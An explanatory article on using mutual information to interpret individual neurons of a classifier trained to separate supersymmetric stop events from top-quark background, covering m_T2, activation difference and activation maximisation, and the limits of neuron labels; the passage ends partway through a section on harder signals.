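# Reading single neurons of a trained classifier with mutual information, and the limits of doing so

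## Neurons, designed variables and mutual information

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as two kinds of particle collision or a thousand kinds of photographed object. A training procedure sets its numerical parameters from labelled examples. The network computes many intermediate numbers, one for each neuron, and nobody decides beforehand what any of them should represent. One way to find out what a neuron represents is to measure how closely its value follows a quantity that people have already defined, over a large set of inputs. Mutual information, a measure of dependence from information theory, can measure this.

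Particle physics is a convenient field for trying the method, because physicists wrote formulas for separating interesting collisions from ordinary ones long before they trained networks to do it. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (Roxlo and Reece, 2018) compares such formulas with a network trained to look for collisions that produce "stops", hypothetical partners of the top quark in supersymmetry. Individual neurons in the network shared a good deal of information with a mass formula from earlier human-designed searches. How much this finding establishes depends on what a neuron computes and on what mutual information does and doesn't measure.

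### The feed-forward classifier

A neuron turns several numbers into one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function f, the activation function:

z = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result z is the neuron's activation on that input. *Jet Substructure at the Large Hadron Collider* (Larkoski, Moult and Nachman, 2017) describes a whole network as a composition of such steps, with linear operations alternating with non-linear functions. The non-linear functions are essential because any chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step.

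The most common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(s) = max(0, s), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative sums by a small constant, which Roxlo and Reece set to 0.1. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and 1.5 and bias 0.2, and receives the inputs 2 and −1. The sum is 1 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. A ReLU neuron would output 0 and a leaky one −0.03.

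Neurons are arranged in layers, with the first layer taking the input data and each later layer taking the activations of the one before it. Such a network is called "feed-forward" because no path leads back to an earlier layer. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Roxlo and Reece's network took 19 numbers describing each collision and had eleven hidden layers, which narrowed from 128 neurons to 2 and contained 284 neurons in total. Each neuron in the first layer therefore had 19 weights and a bias, and each neuron in the second had 128 weights and a bias.

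A classifier that chooses between two classes usually has a single output between 0 and 1, with values near 1 for the class of interest (the signal) and values near 0 for everything else (the background). Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the correct answers. With the common cross-entropy loss, the loss for a signal example is −ln(output), which is about 0.1 for an output of 0.9 and about 2.3 for an output of 0.1. The formula depends only on the output and the correct answer, so the hidden neurons can take any values that help to lower the loss, and any meaning they have must be discovered afterwards.

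### What a label on a neuron claims

A designed variable is a quantity that people defined by formula or by labelling, rather than one the network learned. An example from physics is the mass of a jet, which is a narrow spray of particles produced by a quark, a gluon or a heavy particle's decay. An example from image recognition is whether a picture contains a dog, as judged by a human annotator. Someone who labels a neuron with a designed variable claims that the neuron's activation stands for that variable.

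The weakest version of the claim is that the activation and the variable vary together over some collection of inputs; a measured match of this kind is an alignment. A stronger version is that the activation depends only on the variable. A still stronger version, probably the one most people have in mind when they see a labelled neuron, is that the network also uses the neuron as a stand-in for the variable to reach its answer.

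Roxlo and Reece reason that if the physicists' variables were uniquely good at separating signal from background, they should appear in some form in the network's later layers. They add that even a network performing exactly the physicists' analysis need not represent its intermediate steps in a readable form. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks for Jet Tagging on Quantum Hardware* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the output of a jet classifier, which should depend statistically on established jet quantities if the model uses the information in them. Showing that the model uses this information takes more evidence than an observed dependence.

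A trained feed-forward network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. The probabilities below describe the inputs. If a neuron's activation exceeds 2 on a tenth of the collisions in a dataset, its probability of exceeding 2 is 0.1 for that dataset. A different mixture of collisions would change these probabilities, and with them the mutual information between the same neuron and the same variable.

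### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it. For a variable X with a finite number of possible values,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over the values. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat; one bit is about 0.693 nats. A neuron that is on for half of the inputs and off for the other half has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. One that is on for only a tenth of them has 0.469 bits, because "off" is a fairly safe guess.

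The mutual information of X and Y compares their joint probabilities with the probabilities that they would have if they were independent:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Mutual information also equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), the sum of the two variables' separate uncertainties minus the uncertainty of the pair. It is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is the same in both directions. *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient* (Kinney and Atwal, 2013) lists the properties that make it attractive as a general measure of dependence: it is never negative, it is zero if and only if the two variables are independent, and the variables need not be of the same type.

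Take a neuron that is on for half of the inputs, and a designed variable that is high for half of them. Suppose that they agree (on with high, off with low) on 80% of inputs. The two agreeing combinations then have probability 0.4 each and the two disagreeing ones 0.1 each. Under independence all four would have probability 0.25. So

I = 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits

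Calculating the reduction in uncertainty gives the same answer. The uncertainty about the variable is 1 bit before we observe the neuron. Afterwards the odds are 80 to 20 one way or the other, which leaves 0.722 bits, a reduction of 0.278 bits. The neuron has the same table of probabilities as what communication theory calls a "binary symmetric channel", which flips each bit with probability f, here 0.2. MacKay introduces this channel in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* with the example of a noisy disk drive.

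Many people would expect a larger number. Four correct guesses out of five sounds like a close match, and 0.278 out of a possible 1 does not. The scale is far from linear, as other rates of agreement show when the neuron and the variable each remain evenly split:

| Agreement | Pearson correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.029 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.119 |
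| 80% | 0.6 | 0.278 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.531 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.714 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A neuron that agreed with the variable on only 20% of inputs would also have 0.278 bits of mutual information with it, because inverting the neuron's output would give 80% agreement.

### The normalised form

Raw mutual information is hard to compare from one pair of variables to the next, because a variable with many possible values has more uncertainty to remove. Roxlo and Reece therefore divide by the square root of the product of the two entropies:

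normalised mutual information = I(X;Y) / √(H(X) H(Y))

Mutual information cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies, so for discrete variables the ratio lies between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 only when each variable determines the other. In the 80% example both entropies are 1 bit, so the normalised value equals the raw one, 0.28. A normalised value near 0.3 can therefore mean substantial agreement. The neuron that Roxlo and Reece examined most closely scored 0.31 against the mass formula, but that figure comes from variables with many values and cannot be converted directly into a percentage of agreement.

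Even for on/off variables, the translation depends on how common each value is. Suppose the neuron is on for 10% of inputs, the variable is high for 10%, and both are true on 6%. They agree on 92% of inputs, the normalised mutual information is 0.29, and the variable is high 60% of the time when the neuron is on. If the two were independent, their mutual information would be zero, but they would still agree on 82% of inputs because both are usually off. Percentage agreement is therefore a poor guide for rare features, and mutual information corrects for this well.

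The highest possible normalised value can also be below 1. Suppose that a neuron has only two states, which mark perfectly whether a mass lies above or below its median, and that the masses are sorted into eight equally full groups. The neuron gives 1 bit of information about the mass, which has 3 bits of entropy, so the normalised value is 1/√3, or 0.58. No two-state neuron could score higher against that variable, although 0.58 would look mediocre to a reader who expected a good score to be near 1.

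Dividing by the square root is a convention, and other authors divide by something else. Strehl (2002), comparing groupings of data with known categories, considered dividing by the actual entropies, noted that this favours groupings with many groups, and divided by a worst-case upper bound instead. Scores from different publications are comparable only if the publications normalised them in the same way.

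### Why not use correlation?

The Pearson correlation coefficient, the familiar alternative, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two variables. Roxlo and Reece prefer mutual information because it can handle any non-linear relation. They also write that mutual information is zero when the variables are "completely uncorrelated". Strictly, it is zero only when the variables are independent, since uncorrelated variables can still be strongly dependent.

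Mutual information can detect a relation that correlation misses. Let x take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and let y = x². The positive and negative halves cancel in the covariance, so the Pearson correlation is exactly zero, even though x determines y completely. The mutual information is 1.52 bits, which is the whole entropy of y, and the normalised value is 0.81. The normalised value is below 1 because y does not determine x. For example, y is 4 when x is either −2 or 2. Neurons can easily produce such relations. A neuron that responded to particles far from a reference direction, on either side, would have roughly this relation to the signed angle, and an analyst who relied on correlation alone would discard it.

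*The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) uses Pearson correlation as its main alignment score because it has fixed bounds and can be compared directly across variables. It also reports mutual information as a check for non-linear relations. The paper's objection to mutual information is that it has no upper bound, which makes its size harder to interpret. This is a fair objection to the raw quantity, which, as Kinney and Atwal note, is infinite for continuous variables related by an exact function. The normalised form avoids the problem only after the analyst has sorted continuous values into a finite number of bins.

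In one important case the two measures are interchangeable. If X and Y follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ, their mutual information in nats is

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

For jointly Gaussian variables, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.14 nats of mutual information, 0.9 to 0.83 nats and 0.99 to 1.96 nats, and the mutual information grows without limit as the correlation ρ approaches 1. Because the exact value is known, *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger) and *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (Piras, Peiris and colleagues, 2023) both use Gaussian data to check their estimators.

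Inverting the formula puts mutual information on a correlation-like scale. Kinney and Atwal use 1 − 2^(−2I), with I in bits, which equals ρ² for Gaussian variables and stays between 0 and 1 for all others. For the 0.278 bits of the on/off example, the square root of this expression gives a Gaussian-equivalent correlation of 0.57. This differs slightly from the actual correlation of 0.6 because on/off variables are not Gaussian.

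### Rescaling changes nothing

If F and G are invertible functions, then I(F(X);G(Y)) = I(X;Y). Relabelling the values of a variable does not change its mutual information with another variable, as long as the relabelling can be undone. Kraskov and colleagues give a short proof for continuous variables. A smooth change of variable multiplies the joint density and the product of the separate densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio inside the logarithm. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves the result for continuous one-to-one mappings in general.

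This invariance mostly helps when reading neurons, because the scale of an activation is arbitrary. In a network of ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons, multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. A measure that changed under this rescaling would depend on the scale that training happened to produce.

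A drawback of mutual information is that it cannot show the form of a relation. A neuron has the same mutual information with the mass of a jet, the logarithm of the mass and the square of the mass. Mutual information also cannot distinguish an activation that rises with mass from one that falls, or from one that follows a scrambled but reversible version of the mass. Anyone who wants to label a neuron "computes the logarithm of the mass" has to plot its activation against the mass.

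A leaky ReLU is invertible, so applying it does not change a neuron's exact mutual information with any designed variable. An ordinary ReLU maps every negative sum to zero, so the neuron's output no longer distinguishes between the inputs that produced those sums.

### Processing cannot add information

That loss is an instance of the data-processing inequality. If a variable Z depends on V only through X, then Z can carry no more information about V than X does: I(V;Z) ≤ I(V;X). Kinney and Atwal illustrate it with three children playing telephone, where the third child's words depend at least as strongly on the second child's words as on the first's.

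In a classifier, V is the designed variable, X the input and Z the activation of a neuron. The network computes the activation from the input alone, so no neuron can carry more information about the variable than the input does. When the variable is itself a formula applied to the input, this limit equals the variable's entropy and constrains very little. It matters more for facts that the input records imperfectly, such as which kind of particle started a jet. If the measured particles leave some uncertainty about that, every neuron must leave at least as much.

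The inequality also applies to each layer as a whole. A complete layer cannot contain more information about the variable than the complete layer before it, but a single neuron can contain more than any single neuron before it. Roxlo and Reece trained a small demonstration network on pairs of numbers between −1 and 1 to decide whether their product was negative. If the pairs fill the square evenly, neither number alone carries any information about the answer, but the two together determine it. Some early neurons computed approximately x + y and y − x, and by the fifth hidden layer the network had more or less solved the problem. The layers had gathered into one place information that was already in the input. A neuron that matches a designed variable well is therefore evidence about how the network arranges its information, and the match can improve from layer to layer without violating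 the inequality.

The same reasoning gives an exact standard for the stronger kind of label. If an activation depended on the input only through the designed variable, then fixing the variable would fix the activation, and the mutual information (for variables with finitely many values) would equal the activation's entropy. Any shortfall is variation that the variable does not account for. In the 80% example, the shortfall is 0.722 bits out of 1, so most of the neuron's uncertainty remains after the variable is known, even though four guesses in five are correct.

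### What a match leaves open

The figures calculated above all assume known probabilities. With a real network, an analyst has a finite sample of inputs and has to estimate the probabilities from it, for instance by counting how many inputs fall into each bin, and the choice of bins affects the result. Piras and colleagues call estimating mutual information from samples a long-standing challenge. The first question about a reported match is therefore whether the mutual information was estimated accurately.

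A neuron's score with one variable may come from a different, correlated variable. Heavier jets tend to contain more particles, for example, so a neuron that only counted particles would still share information with the jet mass. Conditional mutual information, the information two variables share once a third is known, can be used to check whether the mass is the right label or a correlated variable explains the match.

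A neuron's mutual information with a designed variable does not show whether the network uses the neuron. It is calculated from the neuron's activations and the variable's values, without any information about the later layers. If all of the neuron's outgoing weights were zero, it would have no influence on the classification, but its mutual information with the variable would not change. Researchers can test whether the network relies on the neuron with experiments that change the network, such as ablation, in which they remove a component or fix its output and measure how performance changes.

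Reading single neurons also assumes that they are the right unit to read. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is a direction with only one nonzero weight. A variable may align well with a direction but poorly with every neuron that contributes to it. A neuron may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, perhaps because the layer represents more features than it has neurons. A label that names only one of those features would be true but badly incomplete. Some physicists have already moved to other units. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* compares jet variables with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) trains probes, small models that predict a designed variable from the activations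 of an entire layer.

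## A supersymmetry classifier with a neuron that tracks a known variable

Roxlo and Reece chose the search for stops as a test case because theorists had already studied it thoroughly, which made it possible to compare what the network learned with strategies people had devised. They trained networks for three combinations of particle masses. The neuron that matched a mass formula comes from the easiest combination, a stop of 750 GeV that decays to a top quark and a neutralino of 1 GeV. The two harder combinations gave neurons that mix several strategies. The gigaelectronvolt, or GeV, is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass and momentum. A proton has a mass of a little under 1 GeV.

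### Telling stops from top quarks

Supersymmetry is a proposed extension of known physics in which every kind of particle has a partner. If stops, the partners of top quarks, exist and are light enough, proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider would produce them in pairs. In the scenario that Roxlo and Reece simulated, each stop decays to a top quark and a neutralino, an electrically neutral particle. Each top quark then decays to a bottom quark and a W boson, and each W boson decays to a neutrino and a charged lepton, here an electron or a muon. The detector records the two leptons and the two jets from the bottom quarks, but the two neutrinos and two neutralinos escape undetected.

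Ordinary collisions also produce pairs of top quarks, in far greater numbers, and those events contain the same visible particles. The classifier therefore has to find signs of two extra, invisible particles. Top pairs made up most of the simulated background, with contributions of the order of 10% from single top quarks produced with a W boson and from pairs of W bosons.

The main clue is the missing transverse (perpendicular to the proton beams) momentum. The protons have almost no transverse momentum before they collide, so the transverse momenta of all the outgoing particles must add up to almost zero. Physicists add up the transverse momenta of the visible particles and attribute any imbalance to invisible ones. A 750 GeV stop releases a lot of energy when it decays to something as light as a 1 GeV neutralino, so some signal events have much more missing momentum than background events.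 But collisions would rarely produce such heavy stops.

The CMS Collaboration (2017), in *Search for top squarks and dark matter particles*, used the same two masses for one of its example signals. CMS, one of the large experiments at the collider, found no excess of two-lepton events in its 2016 data and excluded stops of up to 800 GeV that decay in this way. Roxlo and Reece took both their event selection and the designed variable they compared their neurons with from that search.

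### Deriving the stransverse mass

The designed variable starts from the decay of one W boson to a lepton and a neutrino. Two angles describe the direction of each particle: the azimuthal angle φ, which runs around the beam, and the pseudorapidity η, which is zero for a particle moving at right angles to the beam and grows as its path tilts towards the beam. If the two particles have negligible mass and transverse momenta p_ℓ and p_ν, the mass of the W boson satisfies

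m_W² = 2 p_ℓ p_ν [cosh(Δη) − cos(Δφ)]

where Δη and Δφ are the differences between the particles' angles. The detector gives no information about the neutrino's pseudorapidity, so this formula can't be evaluated directly. But cosh is never less than 1, and putting 1 in its place gives the transverse mass, which cannot exceed the true mass:

m_T² = 2 p_ℓ p_ν [1 − cos(Δφ)] ≤ m_W²

The two are equal when the lepton and the neutrino have the same pseudorapidity. Physicists at CERN used this quantity to measure the W boson's mass, about 80 GeV, after its discovery in 1983.

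A pair of top quarks produces two W bosons and so two neutrinos, and the missing momentum is the sum of the two neutrinos' transverse momenta. In 1999 Lester and Summers, in *Measuring masses of semi-invisibly decaying particles pair produced at hadron colliders*, proposed a way round this. If someone knew how the missing momentum divided between the neutrinos, both transverse masses would be at most m_W, and so would the larger of them. Since nobody knows the division, one tries every possible division, calculates the larger transverse mass for each, and keeps the smallest result:

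m_T2 = min over p₁ + p₂ = p_miss of max[ m_T(ℓ₁, p₁), m_T(ℓ₂, p₂) ]

The true division is among those tried, so the minimum cannot exceed the value for the true division, which cannot exceed m_W. The nickname "stransverse mass" is short for "supersymmetric transverse mass", according to *A Review of the Mass Measurement Techniques* (2010).

Suppose each lepton has a transverse momentum of 100 GeV, the two are 60° apart, and only the leptons and the invisible particles carry transverse momentum. The missing momentum is then 173 GeV and points opposite to the leptons' combined momentum. If one neutrino carries all of it, the larger transverse mass is 254 GeV. If the neutrinos carry equal, parallel halves, it is 180 GeV. It reaches its minimum, 173 GeV, when each neutrino carries 100 GeV in the direction opposite to the other neutrino's lepton. Lally and Lester (2012), in *Properties of MT2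 in the massless limit*, derive a formula for this special situation, m_T2² = 2 p₁ p₂ (1 + cos φ), where p₁ and p₂ are the leptons' transverse momenta and φ is the angle between them. A perfectly measured top pair could not produce this event, because its m_T2 of 173 GeV is more than twice the mass of the W boson.

If the same 173 GeV of missing momentum instead points between the same two leptons, a jet must recoil on the other side to balance the total. Each neutrino can then travel parallel to its own lepton, which makes both transverse masses zero, so m_T2 is also zero. Lester (2011) proves in *The stransverse mass, MT2, in special cases* that this happens whenever the missing momentum lies within the smaller angle between the two leptons, whatever its magnitude.

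In stop events the neutralinos also contribute to the missing momentum, so m_T2 can exceed the W mass, which is its upper limit when only two neutrinos escape. Some background events also exceed this limit. The CMS Collaboration attributes most of them to badly measured jets, which create false missing momentum, and some to events in which the detector missed a real lepton and the analysis picked up a false one from a jet. A smaller number contain a top pair and a Z boson that decays to two more neutrinos, and better measurement would not remove these.

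### The network and its performance

The network did not receive m_T2 or any other mass formula. Its 19 inputs describe the two leptons, two jets and the missing momentum:

- the natural logarithms of all five transverse momenta
- the pseudorapidities of the two leptons and two jets
- the azimuthal angles of those four particles, measured from the direction of the missing momentum and running from 0 to π
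- four signs, which record whether each angle runs clockwise or anticlockwise
- two flags for whether each jet appears to come from a bottom quark

Roxlo and Reece subtracted each input's mean and divided by its standard deviation. The inputs already include a lepton's angle from the missing momentum, so the first layer can use it directly and the network doesn't have to compute it.

The eleven hidden layers contain 128, 64, 32, 16, 16, 8, 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 neurons, all with leaky ReLU activations. The single output neuron uses the hyperbolic tangent, which gives values between −1 and 1. Roxlo and Reece used about 2 million signal and 8 million background events, and held out a fifth of them for testing. They also added a small penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights (L1 regularisation). This pushes unhelpful weights towards zero, so often only a few neurons in a layer have much influence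 on the next.

To judge the result they used the "approximate median significance", a statistic from a public machine-learning contest on Higgs boson data. It estimates how many standard deviations an expected signal would stand above the background. If a selection keeps s signal and b background events,

AMS = √( 2 [ (s + b + 10) ln(1 + s/(b + 10)) − s ] )

The added 10 prevents selections with almost no background from scoring too well. For example, a selection with ten signal events and ten background events scores 2.08 with this term and 2.78 without it.

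For the amount of data in the CMS search, the best cut on m_T2 alone keeps events above 156 GeV and scores 1.56, while the network scores 1.72. Roxlo and Reece conclude that the network performs about as well as m_T2 or slightly better. That seems right, since the gap is about 10% and neither figure has a stated uncertainty. The comparison slightly favors the network if m_T2 is meant to represent the human analysis, because the CMS Collaboration combined m_T2 with the missing momentum and a second version of m_T2 that includes the jets.

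### The scores in three layers

Roxlo and Reece name neurons by layer and position, so L2N12 is neuron 12 of the second hidden layer. They took the neuron with the highest activation difference, a measure of influence explained below, from each of the second, third and fifth hidden layers. They then calculated each neuron's normalised mutual information with m_T2, with the missing momentum and with the network's final output.

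| Neuron | With m_T2 | With missing momentum | With final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 (L2N12) | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Layer 3 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Layer 5 (L5N4) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

They selected neurons by influence rather than by their match with m_T2, which makes the result more convincing. If they had searched all 64 neurons of the second layer for the best match, some of the 0.31 might have been luck.

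Missing momentum is used to compute m_T2, so a neuron that tracked either one would also share information with the other. The missing momentum column helps distinguish the two cases. On the normalised scale, L2N12 shares more than twice as much information with m_T2 as with missing momentum. A neuron that only measured missing momentum would share more with missing momentum than with m_T2.

The plots behind these scores show that the neurons have positive activations only when m_T2 is above the W mass. Below that mass, m_T2 hardly separates signal from background, so a weak response there does little harm to the classification. A leaky ReLU suits this pattern because its slope is shallower below zero. The activation therefore tracks the value of m_T2 above the W mass but mostly indicates only that m_T2 is low below it, and a single score averages over both ranges.

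Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix gives the number or width of the bins used to calculate mutual information, and the 0.31 depends on them. The paper also gives no baseline from an untrained network of the same design. Since m_T2 is a function of the leptons' momenta and the missing momentum, a neuron with random weights on those inputs would probably share some information with it, so it is unclear how much of the 0.31 comes from training.

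### Activation difference

The scores say that L2N12 resembles m_T2 without saying how the neuron calculates its value. Roxlo and Reece looked into this with three methods, and the first was activation difference. They take an event, replace one of its inputs with the value of that input from another event, and record how far the neuron's activation moves. The average size of the movement, divided by the standard deviation of the activation, is the activation difference for that input:

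AD_i(z) = (1/σ_z) × average of | z(x) − z(x with x_i replaced) |

A neuron that copied one input with a bell-shaped distribution would have an activation difference of about 1.13 for that input and zero for every other input. The same procedure can rank neurons by replacing a hidden neuron's activation instead of an input and recording the change in the network's output.

| Input | L2N12 | L5N4 |
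|---|---|---|
| Missing momentum | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Angle of second lepton | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Angle of leading lepton | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Momentum of second lepton | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Momentum of leading lepton | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strongest other input | 0.02 (angle of a jet) | 0.06 (pseudorapidity of second lepton) |

Here the leading lepton is the one with the larger transverse momentum. L2N12 depends almost entirely on the five of its 19 inputs that are used to calculate m_T2. The jets and the pseudorapidities, which are not used to calculate m_T2, have little effect on the neuron. This supports the label more strongly than the mutual information alone, since a neuron could share information with m_T2 through some correlated property of the jets.

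One weakness of the method is an approximation that Roxlo and Reece acknowledge. A replacement value should come from events that resemble the original in every other input, but they draw it from all events, even though the inputs aren't independent. In simulated top pairs, for example, large missing momentum is much rarer when both leptons point away from it. Giving such an event the missing momentum of another can create a combination that top quarks almost never produce, and the neuron's response to it then counts towards the average. This probably doesn't change which inputs matter for L2N12, since the fifth input has more than five times the value of the sixth, but it could well change their order.

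### Activation maximisation

An activation difference has no sign, so it shows that L2N12 depends on the angle of the second lepton but not whether a larger angle raises or lowers the activation. To find the direction, Roxlo and Reece used activation maximisation, which searches for artificial inputs that strongly activate a neuron.

The search starts from random inputs and calculates the gradient of the activation, which is how fast the activation rises as each input increases. It then moves each input a small step in proportion to its gradient, and repeats this until the activation reaches a chosen threshold. For example, suppose a neuron computes 2u + v from the inputs u, v and w. Its gradient is 2 for u, 1 for v and 0 for w. If all three inputs start at zero and the threshold is 10, the search ends at u = 4 and v = 2, with w unchanged. After many searches from different random starting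 points, u and v would have moved to high values, while w would keep its original random distribution. Histograms of the final inputs therefore show which combinations the neuron responds to.

For L2N12, with a threshold of 50, the final inputs cluster in the corner of every histogram where both plotted variables are large. The neuron responds to events with large missing momentum and energetic leptons that are both at large angles from it. Because the inputs cluster at the edge of the permitted range, Roxlo and Reece infer that higher values always raise the activation and that the neuron has no particular target value.

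Roxlo and Reece could have examined the real events with the highest activations. But there may be few such events, and they share many properties that only happen to accompany the ones the neuron responds to. Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it does not use the data. However, nothing keeps the search within physically possible collisions, and networks can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those in their training set. Roxlo and Reece admit that reading the histograms can be "more an art than a science", but it is easy for a neuron as simple as L2N12.

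### The caveman variable

To check their reading, Roxlo and Reece rebuilt the neuron from the histograms as what they call a "caveman variable", because it is so crude. They make histograms of the artificial events for each input, pair of inputs and triplet of inputs, and keep the 20 of each kind with the highest mutual information between inputs. They then fit each cluster of points with a simple function that should be close to 1 inside the cluster and 0 outside. For clusters at the edge of a histogram, the function can keep growing, because these clusters represent directions in which the neuron's response continues to rise. Finally, they fit a weighted sum of these functions to the neuron's real activation, with a penalty that removes the less important terms.

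With only the five inputs in the table above, the caveman variable reproduces L2N12 reasonably well. A linear combination of the five, with no terms for pairs or triplets, also gives a fairly good description. Roxlo and Reece support both judgements with histograms of the substitute against the neuron, so they are judgements by eye. Still, a weighted sum of five numbers is much simpler than a minimisation over every possible division of the missing momentum, which generally requires an iterative computer program.

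### Why something so simple resembles m_T2

The W mass limits how much momentum a neutrino can have at a given angle from its lepton. For a lepton with a transverse momentum of 50 GeV, the condition m_T ≤ 80 GeV allows the neutrino up to about 480 GeV if it travels at 30° to the lepton, but only about 32 GeV if it travels in the opposite direction. Top pairs can therefore have large missing momentum when the neutrinos travel close to their leptons, but rarely when the missing momentum points away from both leptons.

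The simulated events behave this way. Roxlo and Reece call a lepton "opposite" to the missing momentum if the angle between them is more than 120°, and "adjacent" if it is less than 60°. Top-pair events typically have much less missing momentum when both leptons are opposite, and more when both are adjacent. The 750 GeV stops have large missing momentum in either case. An event with large missing momentum and both leptons opposite is therefore a good candidate for a stop. It also has a large m_T2, because any way of dividing the missing momentum between two neutrinos leaves at least one energetic neutrino far from its lepton.

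A result from Lester's paper on special cases helps to explain why even a linear combination works. For massless particles he separates m_T2 into a part that depends on the sizes of the momenta and a part, θ, that depends mainly on the angles between them. Taking logarithms gives

ln m_T2 = ½ ln p_miss + ¼ ln p₁ + ¼ ln p₂ + ln θ

The first three terms are a weighted sum of logarithms that the network receives as inputs. Lester notes that θ depends only mildly on the ratio of the leptons' momenta and is otherwise a function of two angles, which the network also receives. A neuron can follow ln m_T2 with only a rough approximation to the angular part. Its mutual information with m_T2 is the same as with ln m_T2, because invertible rescaling leaves mutual information unchanged. The activation differences of L2N12 fit this account loosely. If the three logarithms had equal spreads, the formula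 would suggest values in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1 for the missing momentum and the two leptons, and the measured values are 0.35, 0.11 and 0.17.

The approximation must fail when the missing momentum lies between the leptons, because m_T2 is then zero and its logarithm is infinite. Those events fall on the shallow side of the leaky ReLU, where errors have less effect on the later layers but still affect the score. m_T2 cannot account for any variation in the activation among events where it is exactly zero.

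"Computes m_T2" is therefore too strong a label for L2N12. The neuron responds to large missing momentum with both leptons pointing away from it, which physicists could calculate without an iterative program. Physicists have looked for such shortcuts too. Lally and Lester propose a fast approximation to m_T2 for triggers, the systems that decide within moments which collisions to record.

### Why the match weakens with depth

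Roxlo and Reece expected to find designed variables in the later layers, but the scores with m_T2 fall from 0.31 in layers 2 and 3 to 0.20 in layer 5. They attribute the drop to the network calculating something different from m_T2, and perhaps more effective, by the fifth layer.

The details of L5N4 support this. It depends mainly on the same five inputs as L2N12, in the same directions, but the missing momentum now has three times the activation difference of the next input. Pseudorapidity now matters too. Activation maximisation shows higher activations when both leptons travel closer to the beam, with a mild tendency towards opposite ends of the detector. This arrangement gives the pair a large combined mass. m_T2 contains no information about motion along the beam, so a neuron that uses such information must differ from m_T2 to some extent.

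Kim, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Deep-Learned Event Variables for Collider Phenomenology*, found a similar departure from m_T2 with a different method. They trained a network to reduce each collision to a single number carrying as much information as possible about the masses of the particles involved. A second network received that number and a set of masses, and was trained to classify whether those masses had generated the collision. When a single particle decayed to one visible and one invisible particle, the learned number matched the transverse mass almost perfectly. For pairs of such particles it matched m_T2 reasonably well but not perfectly, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to m_T2 using only transverse momenta. Their task had no background to reject, so the agreement with L5N4 is suggestive at most. It does show that there can be good reason for a network's output to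 differ from m_T2 even when it is meant to be a variable of this kind.

The scores come from only one neuron per layer, so they cannot rule out that another of the 16 neurons in layer 5 matches m_T2 better than L5N4 does. The information might also be spread over several neurons, none of which would score highly alone. The original expectation was only that some later neurons would have high mutual information with the designed variables, and one neuron with a score of 0.20 does not refute it.

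The first explanation seems more likely for L5N4, given its greater dependence on missing momentum and its use of pseudorapidity. The classifier is trained to separate signal from background, and m_T2 is one of several quantities useful for that. A neuron close to the input can resemble m_T2 because the ingredients are still separate there, while a later neuron can combine m_T2 with whatever else helps. The layer an analyst examines therefore affects the label they choose. In layer 5, the influential neuron shares slightly more information with missing momentum than with m_T2, so an analyst who began there might well have named it after missing momentum, the simpler quantity.

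## Neurons that combine several strategies in the same study

Roxlo and Reece's other two signals are harder to separate from top quarks, and the neurons that separate them are also harder to label. In one, a 350 GeV stop decays to a 200 GeV neutralino; in the other, a 185 GeV stop decays to a 5 GeV neutralino. Each signal has its own network, with the same design as before.

### A stop with little energy to spare

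The 350 GeV stop is only 150 GeV heavier than its neutralino, so it cannot decay to an ordinary top quark, which has a mass of about 173 GeV. It decays directly to a W boson, a bottom quark and the neutralino, leaving only about 65 GeV for their motion. All three move slowly relative to the stop, so most signal events have much less missing momentum than events from the 750 GeV stop.

The exceptions come from initial-state radiation. An incoming quark or gluon sometimes emits a gluon before the collision, and this gluon produces an extra jet. If the jet has a large transverse momentum, the two stops must recoil the other way. The recoil drives both neutralinos in the same direction and so creates missing momentum. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2016) use this effect in *Stop Search in the Compressed Region via Semileptonic Decays* to look for stops whose mass gap is close to the top mass.

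A neutralino that barely moves relative to its stop travels at nearly the stop's velocity, so its share of the stop's momentum is roughly the ratio of their masses, here 200/350, or 0.57. If the two stops recoil with 300 GeV, their neutralinos carry about 170 GeV. Cheng, Gao and Li later tried to measure this mass ratio in two-lepton events, in *Compressed Stop Searches with Two Leptons and Two b-jets* (2017). Two neutrinos also escape from such events, so the measured momenta only narrow the ratio to a range.

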